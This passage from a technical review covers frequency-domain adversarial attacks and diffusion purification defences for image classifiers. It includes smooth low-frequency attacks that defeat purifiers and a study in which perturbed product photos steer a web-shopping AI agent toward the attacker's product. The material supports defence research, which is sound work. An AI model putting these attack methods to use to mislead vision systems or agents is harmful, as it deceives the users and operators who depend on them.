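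To find those parts, they attacked 512 ImageNet pictures with PGD and AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes, using five different networks. They split each picture into Fourier amplitudes and phases, the strengths and positions of its waves. For each frequency, they measured the percentage change in amplitude and the change in phase angle. Both changes tended to be larger at higher frequencies.

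An attack spread evenly over all frequencies would give the same result, because the change is measured as a percentage of the image content, which gets weaker as frequency rises. In the 224-pixel example, an even perturbation at the full limit of 4/255 adds about 0.016 to each coefficient. This is 0.1% of a typical first wave, 9% of the hundredth and 21% of the 223rd. Phase follows a similar pattern, since a small addition shifts the phase of a weak wave more than that of a strong one. The finding is therefore compatible with the nearly even spread that Zhang, Jung and Liang found for PGD perturbations in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019).

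Pei and colleagues also prove two results about the first stage of purification. For a Fourier amplitude $A_0$ in the input and $A_t$ after adding noise, the corrected version in their appendix is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t-A_0)\approx\frac{1-a}{2}-\frac{(1-a)^2}{16\,A_0^2\,a},$$

provided that the wave is much stronger than the noise. The first term is the same for every frequency and grows with the noise, which supports their claim that purification disturbs the entire spectrum. Relative to the wave, however, the disturbance is small at low frequencies. With $a=0.9$ and an amplitude of 10, the typical change is 0.22, or about 2%.

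Their theorem on phase shows the imbalance, because the phase shift depends on the ratio of wave to noise. If the wave is ten times as strong as the noise, its phase typically shifts by about 4 degrees, and if it is only twice as strong, by about 23 degrees. Both theorems describe the noisy image before denoising, so they don't measure how much damage remains in the purified image.

### Copying the input's low frequencies

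FreqPure first adds noise as DiffPure does. It then changes each step of the denoising:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current picture, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean image.
2. A Fourier transform splits both this estimate and the original input into amplitudes and phases.
3. FreqPure replaces the estimate's amplitudes with the input's at every frequency within a radius $D_A$ of zero.
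4. Within another radius, $D_P$, it keeps the estimate's phases within a fixed angle of the input's.
5. The inverse transform turns the result back into an image, from which the method draws the slightly less noisy picture for the next step.

The phase rule is looser because Pei and colleagues found that attacks disturb phases at all frequencies, so copying the phases would preserve the perturbation. In tests on CIFAR-10, the best settings were $D_A=3$, $D_P=2$ and an angle of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The radii $D_A$ and $D_P$ cover 25 of the 1,024 amplitudes and 9 of the 1,024 phases in each colour channel. The highest frequency copied along a row has a period of 16 pixels, half the image width.

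Copying so little may help because, in the Gaussian model, ordinary purification randomly changes strong, slow waves by several times more than an ordinary attack does. Copying the amplitude replaces this random error with the smaller adversarial one.

The ablation used AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Amplitudes copied | Phases kept close | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.79% | 71.68% |
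| Yes | No | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| No | Yes | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Yes | Yes | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Either change alone raises accuracy under attack by about five points. Using both raises it almost no further, but recovers the clean accuracy that copying amplitudes alone loses. Accuracy under attack was measured on 512 images, and the full method's result varied by about two points between runs, so the differences in this measure among the last three rows mean little.

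On ImageNet, FreqPure reached 71.88% accuracy on clean images and 59.77% under PGD at 4/255. Under attack, the next-best purifier in the comparison had 56.54% accuracy, and the best adversarially trained network had 39.11%. The ImageNet attacks ran for only 20 steps, compared with 200 for PGD on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 results also call for caution. FreqPure's accuracy was 77.35% under AutoAttack but 59.39% under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger of the two, so it probably failed to handle the defence's randomness or its long chain of denoising steps. Under whichever attack did more harm, FreqPure was less accurate than an adversarially trained network of the same type, which scored 63.38%. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that accurate gradients are hard to compute, which makes their defence and earlier ones hard to evaluate.

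### MANI-Pure and noise by band

In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to improve the first stage too. They observe that common attacks concentrate their perturbations at high frequencies, so they aim to add more noise at those frequencies and less where the object's main structure lies.

Their method splits the input's Fourier spectrum into bands, eight in the best setting, and computes the average amplitude $M_i$ in each. Every band gets a weight

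$$w_i=\frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma}+\epsilon_0},$$

where $\gamma$, typically 1.8, controls how strongly weak bands count and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weak bands, which are mostly the high-frequency ones, get the largest weights. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map $W$ with one value per pixel, and the method multiplies the Gaussian noise by this map before adding it to the image.

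As written, the last step doesn't produce noise that is stronger at high frequencies. Multiplying independent noise by the map $W$ changes how strong the noise is at each pixel and in total, but the values at different pixels remain independent. The average power is therefore the same at every Fourier frequency, namely the mean of $W^2$. To make the noise stronger at particular frequencies, the method would have to filter it in the Fourier domain.

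For the denoising stage, MANI-Pure reuses FreqPure's rules for amplitude and phase. Huang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10, using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, as the classifier:

| Weighted noise | FreqPure's denoising | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 86.52% | 85.55% |
| Yes | No | 87.30% | 86.33% |
| No | Yes | 91.77% | 90.17% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.14% | 91.02% |

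Most of the improvement comes from FreqPure's denoising. The weighted noise adds less than one point under attack, though it adds 2.4 points on clean images when combined with FreqPure.

The attack in this table seems weak, since it ran for ten steps and reduced the accuracy of ordinary diffusion purification by less than one point. With a conventional WideResNet classifier, the same paper reports much lower accuracy under PGD: 56.84% for DiffPure, 59.39% for FreqPure and 61.32% for MANI-Pure. The difference between FreqPure and MANI-Pure is about ten of 512 images. On ImageNet, with CLIP as the classifier, MANI-Pure scored 73.1% on clean images and 67.3% under PGD at 4/255.

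More recent work by Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, raises doubts about adapting the noise to each input. They tested purifiers in front of an AI agent that chooses products on web-shop pages. One purifier estimates which region needs more noise, and another estimates a noise level for each image. Neither estimate made the agent more robust than a single fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount. The attackers didn't know about the defence and could change pixels by up to 64/255, far more than in the classifier tests. The experiments didn't include MANI-Pure, so its weighting could behave differently.

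### When the attack lies in the copied frequencies

FreqPure and MANI-Pure take their low-frequency information from an input that an attacker may have altered, so they should also preserve an attack placed in the low frequencies. This is an inference from the algorithm, and neither paper reports an attack restricted to low frequencies, even in its appendices.

The clearest case is a uniform colour shift, which changes the Fourier amplitude at zero frequency, the total brightness of a colour channel. FreqPure copies this amplitude from the input at every step, so the purified image has the same average colour as the attacked one, apart from any clipping of pixel values. Amplitude changes in the other copied waves also survive in full. A phase change of less than 0.2 radians could disappear if the diffusion model produces the original phase, because the rule allows the phase to differ from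 the input's by that much.

FreqPure may not be much worse than DiffPure in this respect. For a 32-pixel image at $t^*=0.1$, DiffPure's gain under the Gaussian model is at least 0.90 at every frequency that FreqPure copies, so most of the perturbation would survive DiffPure too. But copying prevents the diffusion model from using the rest of the scene to correct the amplitude. It also removes much of the randomness that a smooth attack would have to overcome.

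The risk depends on how many frequencies the defence copies and how much the classifier relies on them. On CIFAR-10, the copied frequencies are so low that they may be of little use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues' attacks on a CIFAR-10 model mostly failed when restricted to a similarly small block of frequencies. ImageNet classifiers depend more on low frequencies, but Pei and colleagues report their choice of radii only for CIFAR-10.

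The PGD attack on FreqPure was not confined to high frequencies, so it could have perturbed the low frequencies that FreqPure copies. With accurate gradients, it should have favoured them, because perturbations there pass through the purifier more easily. The accuracy FreqPure kept under this attack is therefore some evidence against a very large weakness at low frequencies, at least on CIFAR-10. The evidence is limited because the attack used an approximate gradient from a shortened denoising process, and a search restricted to low frequencies might succeed where this one failed.

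## How diffusion purifiers fare against low-frequency attacks

The Gaussian model of purification predicts that most of a smooth perturbation survives, but published results are mixed. In one test, purifying images attacked in the frequency domain restored nearly all of the classifier's accuracy, while in another, a smooth attack cut accuracy to almost zero. The main difference is that only the second attack's calculation included the purifier.

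### Changing amplitudes and phases

The favourable result comes from Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*. Their attacks on ImageNet pictures alter the Fourier amplitudes $M$, the phases $\varphi$, the pixels, or several of these together. The attacked image is

$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left[M\,\delta_{\text{mag}}\;e^{i(\varphi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right]+\delta_{\text{pixel}} .$$

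The attack chooses the three perturbations to minimise

$$\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2-L\big(f(x'),y\big),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for visible distortion. There is no hard limit on size. (The paper prints the loss with the opposite sign, which would help the classifier, but its text describes the attack in this form.)

The table gives accuracy for a convolutional network and two transformers, with DiffPure's method at $t^*=0.15$. The ranges cover five combinations of perturbations.

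| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 1.0–13.0% | 70.1% | 64.3–67.1% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 0.1–1.9% | 76.0% | 74.5–75.0% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 0.0–0.1% | 78.8% | 77.3–77.4% |

In the example picture that Amerehi and Healy analysed, the perturbations for ResNet-50 lay mainly at high frequencies and those for the two transformers at middle to low frequencies. Purification brought the transformers to within two percentage points of their accuracy on purified clean images, but left ResNet-50 three to six points below its own. If the spectra in that picture are typical, these results seem to contradict the gain argument.

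The objective explains much of this, because it contains the classifier $f$ but no purifier, which makes these grey-box attacks. The description of the set-up mentions computing gradients through the purification process, but the results include no attack that did so. The perturbations were also so faint that Amerehi and Healy magnified them 20 times to show them. A faint perturbation fitted to the classifier alone may push an image only just across a decision boundary, and the purifier's random changes can push it back even if most of the perturbation survives.

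Results at other noise levels fit this explanation. With Swin-B, average accuracy on attacked images fell from 79.4% at $t^*=0.1$ to 77.3% at $t^*=0.15$. If a strong perturbation had remained after purification, more noise should have raised accuracy.

Two other papers question whether purifiers restore the original image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested them in a deterministic white-box setting, where randomness could not protect them, and concluded that they rely on randomness to evade attacks and "lack the ability to purify adversarial perturbations". *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they smoothed or redirected a perturbation more often than they reversed it.

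In Amerehi and Healy's comparison with adversarial training, purification averaged 66.2% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 39.5%. The comparison is biased towards purification, because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network but did not account for the purifier. None of the attacks was restricted to low frequencies.

### Getting a gradient through the purifier

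An attack on the full pipeline needs a gradient through a large network that runs a hundred times or more. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) list three obstacles: the gradient can vanish or explode, storing the intermediate results takes too much memory, and fresh noise makes each gradient unreliable. BPDA with the identity function, the usual workaround for a missing gradient, works poorly here. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this is because diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, whereas filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity.

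DiffAttack saves memory by recomputing one segment of the process at a time. At intermediate steps, it also tries to push the partly purified picture away from the noisy picture at the same step. Compared with earlier attacks, it lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 70.6% in its original tests to 46.9%. Earlier that year, Lee and Kim had lowered it to 48.3% with an approximate gradient in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

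Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks. One error, caused by rounding the time steps differently on the forward and backward passes, was as large as the gradient in a test on one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual setting. With corrected gradients, an ordinary AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 48.1% in ten steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, reduced accuracy to 45.7% with exact gradients.

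These four results lie within three points of each other, so the accuracy of a single purification under l-infinity attacks seems fairly well established. The attacks are less consistent. In Du and colleagues' rerun of DiffAttack, accuracy was 55.5%.

### Voting over repeated purifications

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu et al., 2024) points out that testing one purification per image understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. If a purified copy of an attacked image gets the right label with probability $p$, then $N$ independent copies all get it with probability $p^N$. For $p=0.9$ and ten copies, this is about 35%.

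Kassis and colleagues propose a majority vote, in which the defender purifies the image $N$ times with fresh noise, classifies every copy and takes the most common answer. If each copy has a probability $p=0.9$ of being classified correctly, a majority of ten copies is right 99.8% of the time. But voting strengthens whichever answer is already more common. If $p$ is 0.4 and the wrong copies all agree, a vote over 128 copies is right only about 1% of the time. An attack therefore has to change the typical purified copy, because occasional errors are outvoted.

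The table below gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on 256 images. GDMP is a purifier that also guides the denoising with the input image. The first three results are for AutoAttack at 8/255, and the last is for the smooth attack.

| Purifier | All 10 copies right | Vote of 10 | Vote of 128 | Vote of 128, smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.2% | 39.5% | 47.7% | 3.1% |
| GDMP | 7.0% | 16.8% | 32.8% | 0.4% |

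Voting clearly helps against AutoAttack but gives almost no protection against the smooth attack. Purifying 128 copies takes about 27 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with five seconds for one. In a similar test, Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications and measured an accuracy of 42.8% with one type of diffusion model and 35.3% with another.

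### A smooth attack under a perceptual limit

Kassis and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks change individual pixels sharply compared with their neighbours, and that the purifier's noise easily masks such changes. Their alternative spreads each change over neighbouring pixels. In place of a limit on pixel values it uses LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that compares two images by how an image-recognition network responds to them. In the notation used earlier for the pipeline, the aim is roughly

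$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb E\big[L(f(g(x')),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')\le 0.05 ,$$

where the average runs over the purifier's noise.

On ImageNet, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% with all three classifiers tested, including a transformer, and GDMP's to at most 0.4%, or one image in 256. In each case, the defender took a vote over eight copies. With the same kind of vote under AutoAttack at 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy was about 30% on a convolutional network and 33% on the transformer. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier didn't help, as accuracy under the smooth attack was 0.8%.

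On ImageNet, accuracy after purification is around 65% when a frequency-domain attack on ResNet-50 ignores the purifier, around 30% when an l-infinity attack includes it, and zero when a smooth attack under a perceptual limit includes it. The classifiers and perturbation sizes differ, so comparing these figures gives only a rough measure of each factor's effect. Still, a large part of the gap seems to come from including the purifier, since the l-infinity attack lowers accuracy without requiring smooth perturbations.

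The remaining drop from about 30% to zero fits the prediction that smooth perturbations have a high gain, but it doesn't prove it, because the attack's perturbation isn't purely low-frequency. The attack has no frequency cut-off, and on CIFAR-10 each smoothing step covers an area only a few pixels wide. The attack also smooths the photograph itself, so the difference between the attacked and original images includes the fine detail that the smoothing removed.

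In a theorem about adaptive attacks in general, Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with accurate gradients exploits the diffusion model more than the classifier, by steering the diffusion model to generate images that the classifier gets wrong. The diffusion model's weights never change, so the theorem mainly restates that the attacker can influence every denoising step through the input. Still, it offers a real alternative to the gain account. The perturbation might cause the purifier to add a harmful change of its own, rather than pass through nearly unchanged.

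### Comparing perceptual and l-infinity limits

An LPIPS limit of 0.05 has no equivalent in brightness levels. Brightening a whole picture by ten levels breaks an l-infinity limit of 8/255 at every pixel, yet a viewer might hardly notice. Fine noise of eight levels in a clear sky stays within that limit and can be easy to see. An attacker who moves from an l-infinity limit to an LPIPS limit therefore gains some possible perturbations and loses others.

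Using an LPIPS limit instead of the 8/255 limit probably favours the attacker when perturbations are smooth, since Kassis and colleagues say that low-frequency changes allow larger perturbations. The smooth attack therefore differs from AutoAttack in both the shape and the permitted size of its perturbations, and the results don't separate the two effects. Separating them would require testing an unsmoothed attack under the same LPIPS limit, or the smooth attack under the 8/255 limit.

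Another test by Kassis and colleagues suggests that dropping the l-infinity limit matters in itself. StAdv, an older attack that slightly shifts parts of the image without limiting how much pixel values change, also defeated every purified classifier under majority voting. But it caused severe visible damage to ImageNet pictures, so the researchers rejected it as an attack for large images.

The paper says that its LPIPS limit guarantees imperceptibility, citing earlier work that used the same threshold. It supports this with example pictures but no viewing study, which would be stronger evidence. LPIPS is itself based on a neural network, and the attack optimises directly against it, so a low score could partly be because LPIPS misses changes that people can see.

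### TARO and a learned model of perturbations

A different kind of purifier did much better against the same attack. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas don't run the diffusion process backwards from a noisy picture. They start with the attacked image and improve it over several rounds. In each round of the two-level version, the method adds a little noise to one copy and more noise to another, and the diffusion model denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a detailed estimate $u_f$, and the other gives a coarse one, $u_c$. The image then moves towards the target

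$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c).$$

With $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the target blends the two estimates. Values above 1 exaggerate the detail that separates them. Without an extra term to keep the estimates consistent, $\gamma=1.5$ worked best against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10.

By itself, this combination shouldn't remove a smooth perturbation from a Gaussian image. If the two estimates have gains $g_f$ and $g_c$ at some frequency, the target has a gain of

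$$g_c+\gamma\,(g_f-g_c).$$

In the earlier example, the first, tenth and hundredth waves have variances of 100, 1 and 0.01. If the two noise variances are 1 and 4, and $\gamma=1.5$, the gains are 1.00, 0.65 and 0.01. Repeating the step removes more of the tenth wave but leaves the first almost unchanged. Any success against slow waves must therefore come from the diffusion model's use of context or from some other part of the defence.

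Wesego and Rooshenas tested the smooth attack on CIFAR-10 with a variant called TARO-2-AA, which adds a second model, trained on generated attacks, that estimates how likely the difference between the input and the purified image is to be an adversarial perturbation. An earlier method, AAOpt, uses this second model with a single noise level. One-step denoising removes the added noise in a single pass. DiffPure-EDM is DiffPure's procedure with another diffusion model, and in the transfer test the attacker computed the adversarial images against it.

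| Defence | Direct attack | Transfer from DiffPure-EDM |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% | not reported |
| DiffPure-EDM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1% | 94.7% |

A separate group obtained the zeros with a different diffusion model, so the collapse in *DiffBreak* is less likely to have depended on one implementation. The high figures are harder to interpret because they come from 64 images and three trials. If every trial used the same images, the 95% range around 90.1% runs from about 80% to 95%, which includes AAOpt's result. AAOpt already had most of the robustness, so the multiple noise levels may have added little. The paper gives no result for plain TARO under this attack.

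Plain TARO may well be weaker. Under PGD, the two-level version scored 88.3% against l-infinity perturbations but 69.2% against l2 perturbations. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the lower l2 score to smoother or more spread-out distortions. Adding a consistency term raised it to 89.0%.

Gradients are another concern, because the attacker has to differentiate through the purifier's own optimisation. Wesego and Rooshenas give the example of CLIPure, an earlier defence whose reported robust accuracy of 91.1% fell to 0.0% when the attack used correct gradients. They also ran AutoAttack through TARO's complete optimisation on 128 images. Accuracy was 71.1% for plain TARO and 87.5% for TARO-2-AA. This supports the variant they used against the smooth attack, although AutoAttack doesn't specifically search for smooth changes.

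In the transfer test, smooth perturbations that fooled the classifier behind DiffPure-EDM every time had almost no effect behind TARO-2-AA, even though both defences used the same diffusion model. The perturbations may have passed through DiffPure-EDM and fooled the classifier directly, in which case TARO-2-AA must have removed them, probably with the help of its perturbation model. Or they may have worked by exploiting DiffPure-EDM's particular denoising process, as *DiffBreak*'s theorem suggests. Showing the same images to the classifier without a purifier would help to distinguish these explanations.

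### Smooth attacks on a shopping agent

Many evaluations still rely on standard attacks. *NADD* (2026) and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) both introduce diffusion purifiers and measure robustness with PGD and AutoAttack. The November 2026 web-shop experiments by Lin and colleagues did include low-frequency attacks, within their l-infinity limit of 64/255. The changes were visible, but people could still recognise the products.

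Without a defence, the low-frequency attacks made the agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 pages. Lin and colleagues combined them with attacks designed to survive web processing and scored each defence against the most effective attack on each page. The table compares attackers who didn't know about the purifier with those who computed their attacks through it. The region-based purifier, DC-4, adds more noise where the model's attention is highest, and the third version adds more noise elsewhere too.

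| Purifier | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, $t^*=0.2$ | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Region-based (DC-4) | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Region-based, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Accuracy again falls much further when the attacker knows about the purifier, but it stays far above the near-zero figures in *DiffBreak*. Lin and colleagues' attacker aimed for one particular wrong product, which is harder than causing any error, and averaged over only two noise draws per step, while the *DiffBreak* attack used up to 128. Running the aware attack for longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy with fixed noise from 95% to 80%, so the figures in the table are probably too high. The aware attacker could also use either an unrestricted or a low-frequency perturbation, and the scores don't show which did more damage.

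Lin and colleagues measured how much of the low-frequency perturbations remained in the attacked product photo after purification. The median was 91% of the energy for DC-4 and 62% for a fixed noise level of 0.4. If these are shares of the original energy, the purifiers kept about 95% and 79% of the perturbation's length, which strongly supports a high gain at low frequencies. Yet with DC-4 the agent chose correctly on 87.5% of pages when the attacker didn't know about the purifier. A perturbation can evidently keep most of its energy and lose its effect, which may also have happened in the tests by Amerehi and Healy.

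Smooth perturbations also help to explain why estimating a noise level for each image didn't beat using a fixed one. SSNI, the purifier that does this, estimated a level only about 1% higher on the attacked photos, because the low-frequency changes looked like clean content. When the attacker didn't know about SSNI, its accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level with the same accuracy on clean pages.

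But the low-frequency attacks mostly failed after ordinary web processing. When the site shrank the photo to half its width, compressed it as a JPEG and enlarged it again, they succeeded on only 2 of 60 pages, compared with 31 for attacks designed for such processing. A low-frequency perturbation should pass through these steps almost unchanged, so here too it may have remained in the image but lost its effect on the agent.

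## Training on low-frequency attacks and detecting them

A defence can also leave a smooth perturbation in the image. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to classify the image correctly despite the perturbation, while a detector flags the image so that the system can refuse it.

### Adversarial training within a frequency band

Adversarial training solves a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

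An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked images. Maiya and colleagues restrict the inner search to a set of frequencies $B$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;\delta\in B}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Like that of Guo and colleagues, the attack confines the perturbation to a frequency band by masking the gradient's cosine coefficients. Under an l-infinity limit, it then takes the sign of every value, which puts part of the perturbation back outside the band. For example, taking the sign of a sine wave gives a square wave, which has 19% of its energy at three or more times the original frequency.

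One study trained ResNet-18 networks on attacks in four separate frequency bands, and then on attacks at each of 64 frequencies, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. On all three datasets, training on any band, including the lowest, protected the network against attacks in that band. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly broad range of other frequencies, more so than training on low frequencies did.

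To measure the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, Maiya and colleagues mixed low- and high-frequency perturbations during training and varied the weight on each. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies raised robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images, but ImageNet robustness fell steeply once low frequencies had 90% of the weight. They attribute this drop to neglecting the middle frequencies, which also matter on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed as the weight on low frequencies grew, because that dataset depends more on high frequencies.

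Other work finds that robustness to one attack carries over poorly to others. *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (2020) trained classifiers against l-infinity attacks on either the pixels or the DCT coefficients, and each had very poor robustness to the attack it was not trained on. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), low-frequency PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 79% of 400 samples against models that process images and text, and high-frequency PGD was also effective. If a defender trains on only one band, an attacker can therefore try the other.

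### What ordinary adversarial training leaves exposed

Adversarial training that isn't restricted to a frequency band can make a classifier less robust to low-frequency noise. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed l2 size to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, an adversarially trained classifier made more than twice as many errors as an ordinary one. Adversarial training greatly improved robustness to high-frequency noise.

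Yin and colleagues' results on common types of image damage follow a similar pattern. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies, while shot noise affects high frequencies. AutoAugment trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, but Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from that mixture.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean | Fog | Reduced contrast | Shot noise |
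|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 67.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.3% |
| Low-pass filter before the classifier | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% |

The low-pass filter is a rough approximation of a reconstruction step. It made fog and reduced contrast more damaging even when the classifier was trained on filtered images, probably because the classifier had to rely more on the frequencies these corruptions affect.

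AutoAugment did best on both kinds of low-frequency damage without losing accuracy on clean images, so varied training images seem to help. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports another partial remedy, a form of adversarial training that produced models able to withstand both low-frequency and high-frequency noise on CIFAR-10. But these tests used fixed or random patterns, whereas an attacker would search for the most damaging one.

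Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. This made it more robust to individual low-frequency waves but lowered its accuracy under the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Real fog has a spatial structure that random noise lacks, so matching the spectrum evidently wasn't enough. Maiya and colleagues describe this work as having found that low-frequency training doesn't protect against low frequencies, which omits the improvement against individual waves.

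### Relying on coarse content

A classifier that bases its answers on coarse shapes might seem harder to fool. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by adding two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

$$L+\lambda_1\|h(x)-h(x_{\text{low}})\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|h(x)-h(x_{\text{high}})\|_2^2 .$$

Here $h$ gives the class scores, and $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ keep only the image's low and high frequencies, respectively. The first penalty pushes the classifier to give similar scores to an image and its blurred version.

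With the low-frequency penalty alone, accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.03 reached 41% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs whose information is mostly at low frequencies. It was 0% on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Using both penalties raised accuracy to at most 12% on CIFAR-10 and at most 36% on the ten-class ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports a related experiment in which a model relying only on low-frequency content had no resistance to PGD.

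The penalties worked better when added to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 55% accuracy under attack and 84% on clean images. Adding a high-frequency penalty raised accuracy under attack to 60% and left clean accuracy unchanged. On SVHN, adding both penalties raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 66% and lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 92%. Bernhard and colleagues tested these models with ordinary PGD, so the gains may not extend to attacks confined to low frequencies.

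### Training on noise and colour shifts together

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of training for both kinds of attack. It combines ordinary l-infinity and l2 attacks with attacks that shift colours across the whole picture. These shifts are mostly low-frequency but have no strict pixel limit, so they aren't equivalent to a masked PGD attack.

TaFD groups known attacks by their spectra and trains a small network to identify which group an image's attack belongs to. Each image then goes to a part of the classifier that specialises in that group. The table gives results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. ACE is one of the colour attacks, and RAMP and MNG are earlier methods of joint training. FACE is a preprocessing defence that compresses different frequency bands and rebuilds the input.

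| Method | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| FACE | 74.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% |

TaFD has the best balance, but training on l-infinity attacks alone gave 25.5% accuracy against those attacks, nearly twice TaFD's accuracy. TaFD's use of frequency accounts for only part of its improvement. Averaged over seven attacks, accuracy was 31.9% for the full method, 29.4% without the frequency masks, and 26.0% without sorting images into groups. On Tiny ImageNet with the same network, MNG had a higher average accuracy than TaFD, 14.1% to 12.2%. All the images were only 32 pixels wide.

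Xie and colleagues also tried to fool the network that assigns images to groups. Their attack almost always caused a wrong assignment with l-infinity perturbations, but it didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy any further. Having to fool both networks with one perturbation may have made the attack less effective against the classifier. A different adaptive attack could still lower its accuracy more.

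### Are low frequencies hard to defend or rarely sampled?

Sharma and colleagues left this question open. The band-restricted experiments support the sampling explanation, since classifiers trained on low-frequency attacks became more robust to them.

There is also a reason to expect some inherent difficulty. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. To first order, an attacker with an l2 limit $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, or by $\epsilon\|g_{\text{low}}\|_2$ using low frequencies alone. Suppose that recognising the object requires the gradient to have at least a certain component along some useful direction $u$, so that $g\cdot u\ge C$. The shortest possible gradient then has length

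$$\frac{C}{\|u\|_2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{C}{\|u_{\text{high}}\|_2}\quad\text{if } g_{\text{low}}=0 ,$$

where $u_{\text{high}}$ is the part of $u$ outside the low-frequency block. If three quarters of the squared length of $u$ lies at low frequencies, removing all sensitivity there doubles the shortest gradient. The classifier then becomes twice as sensitive to an unrestricted attack.

Xie and colleagues derive this trade-off for colour changes, but the same algebra applies to any fixed set of directions. The derivation covers small perturbations and a model that is completely insensitive to them, whereas real training only needs to reduce sensitivity. Still, it suggests that low frequencies should be harder to defend on datasets where they carry more of the useful information. Maiya and colleagues found a loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet, which is consistent with this.

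Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that sampling isn't the only problem. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model concentrate at low frequencies. Adversarial training keeps attacking the current model, so it should sample more of these perturbations as training proceeds, yet the finished model remains vulnerable to them.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Sampling low frequencies more often should help, but the classifier will probably lose some clean accuracy or some robustness at other frequencies. It is unclear how much it would lose under the conditions Sharma and colleagues tested, because Maiya and colleagues trained their ImageNet models against much smaller perturbations. The best band to sample also depends on the data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), an ordinary ImageNet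 model relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did, but still relied strongly on middle frequencies.

### Detectors based on spatial frequency

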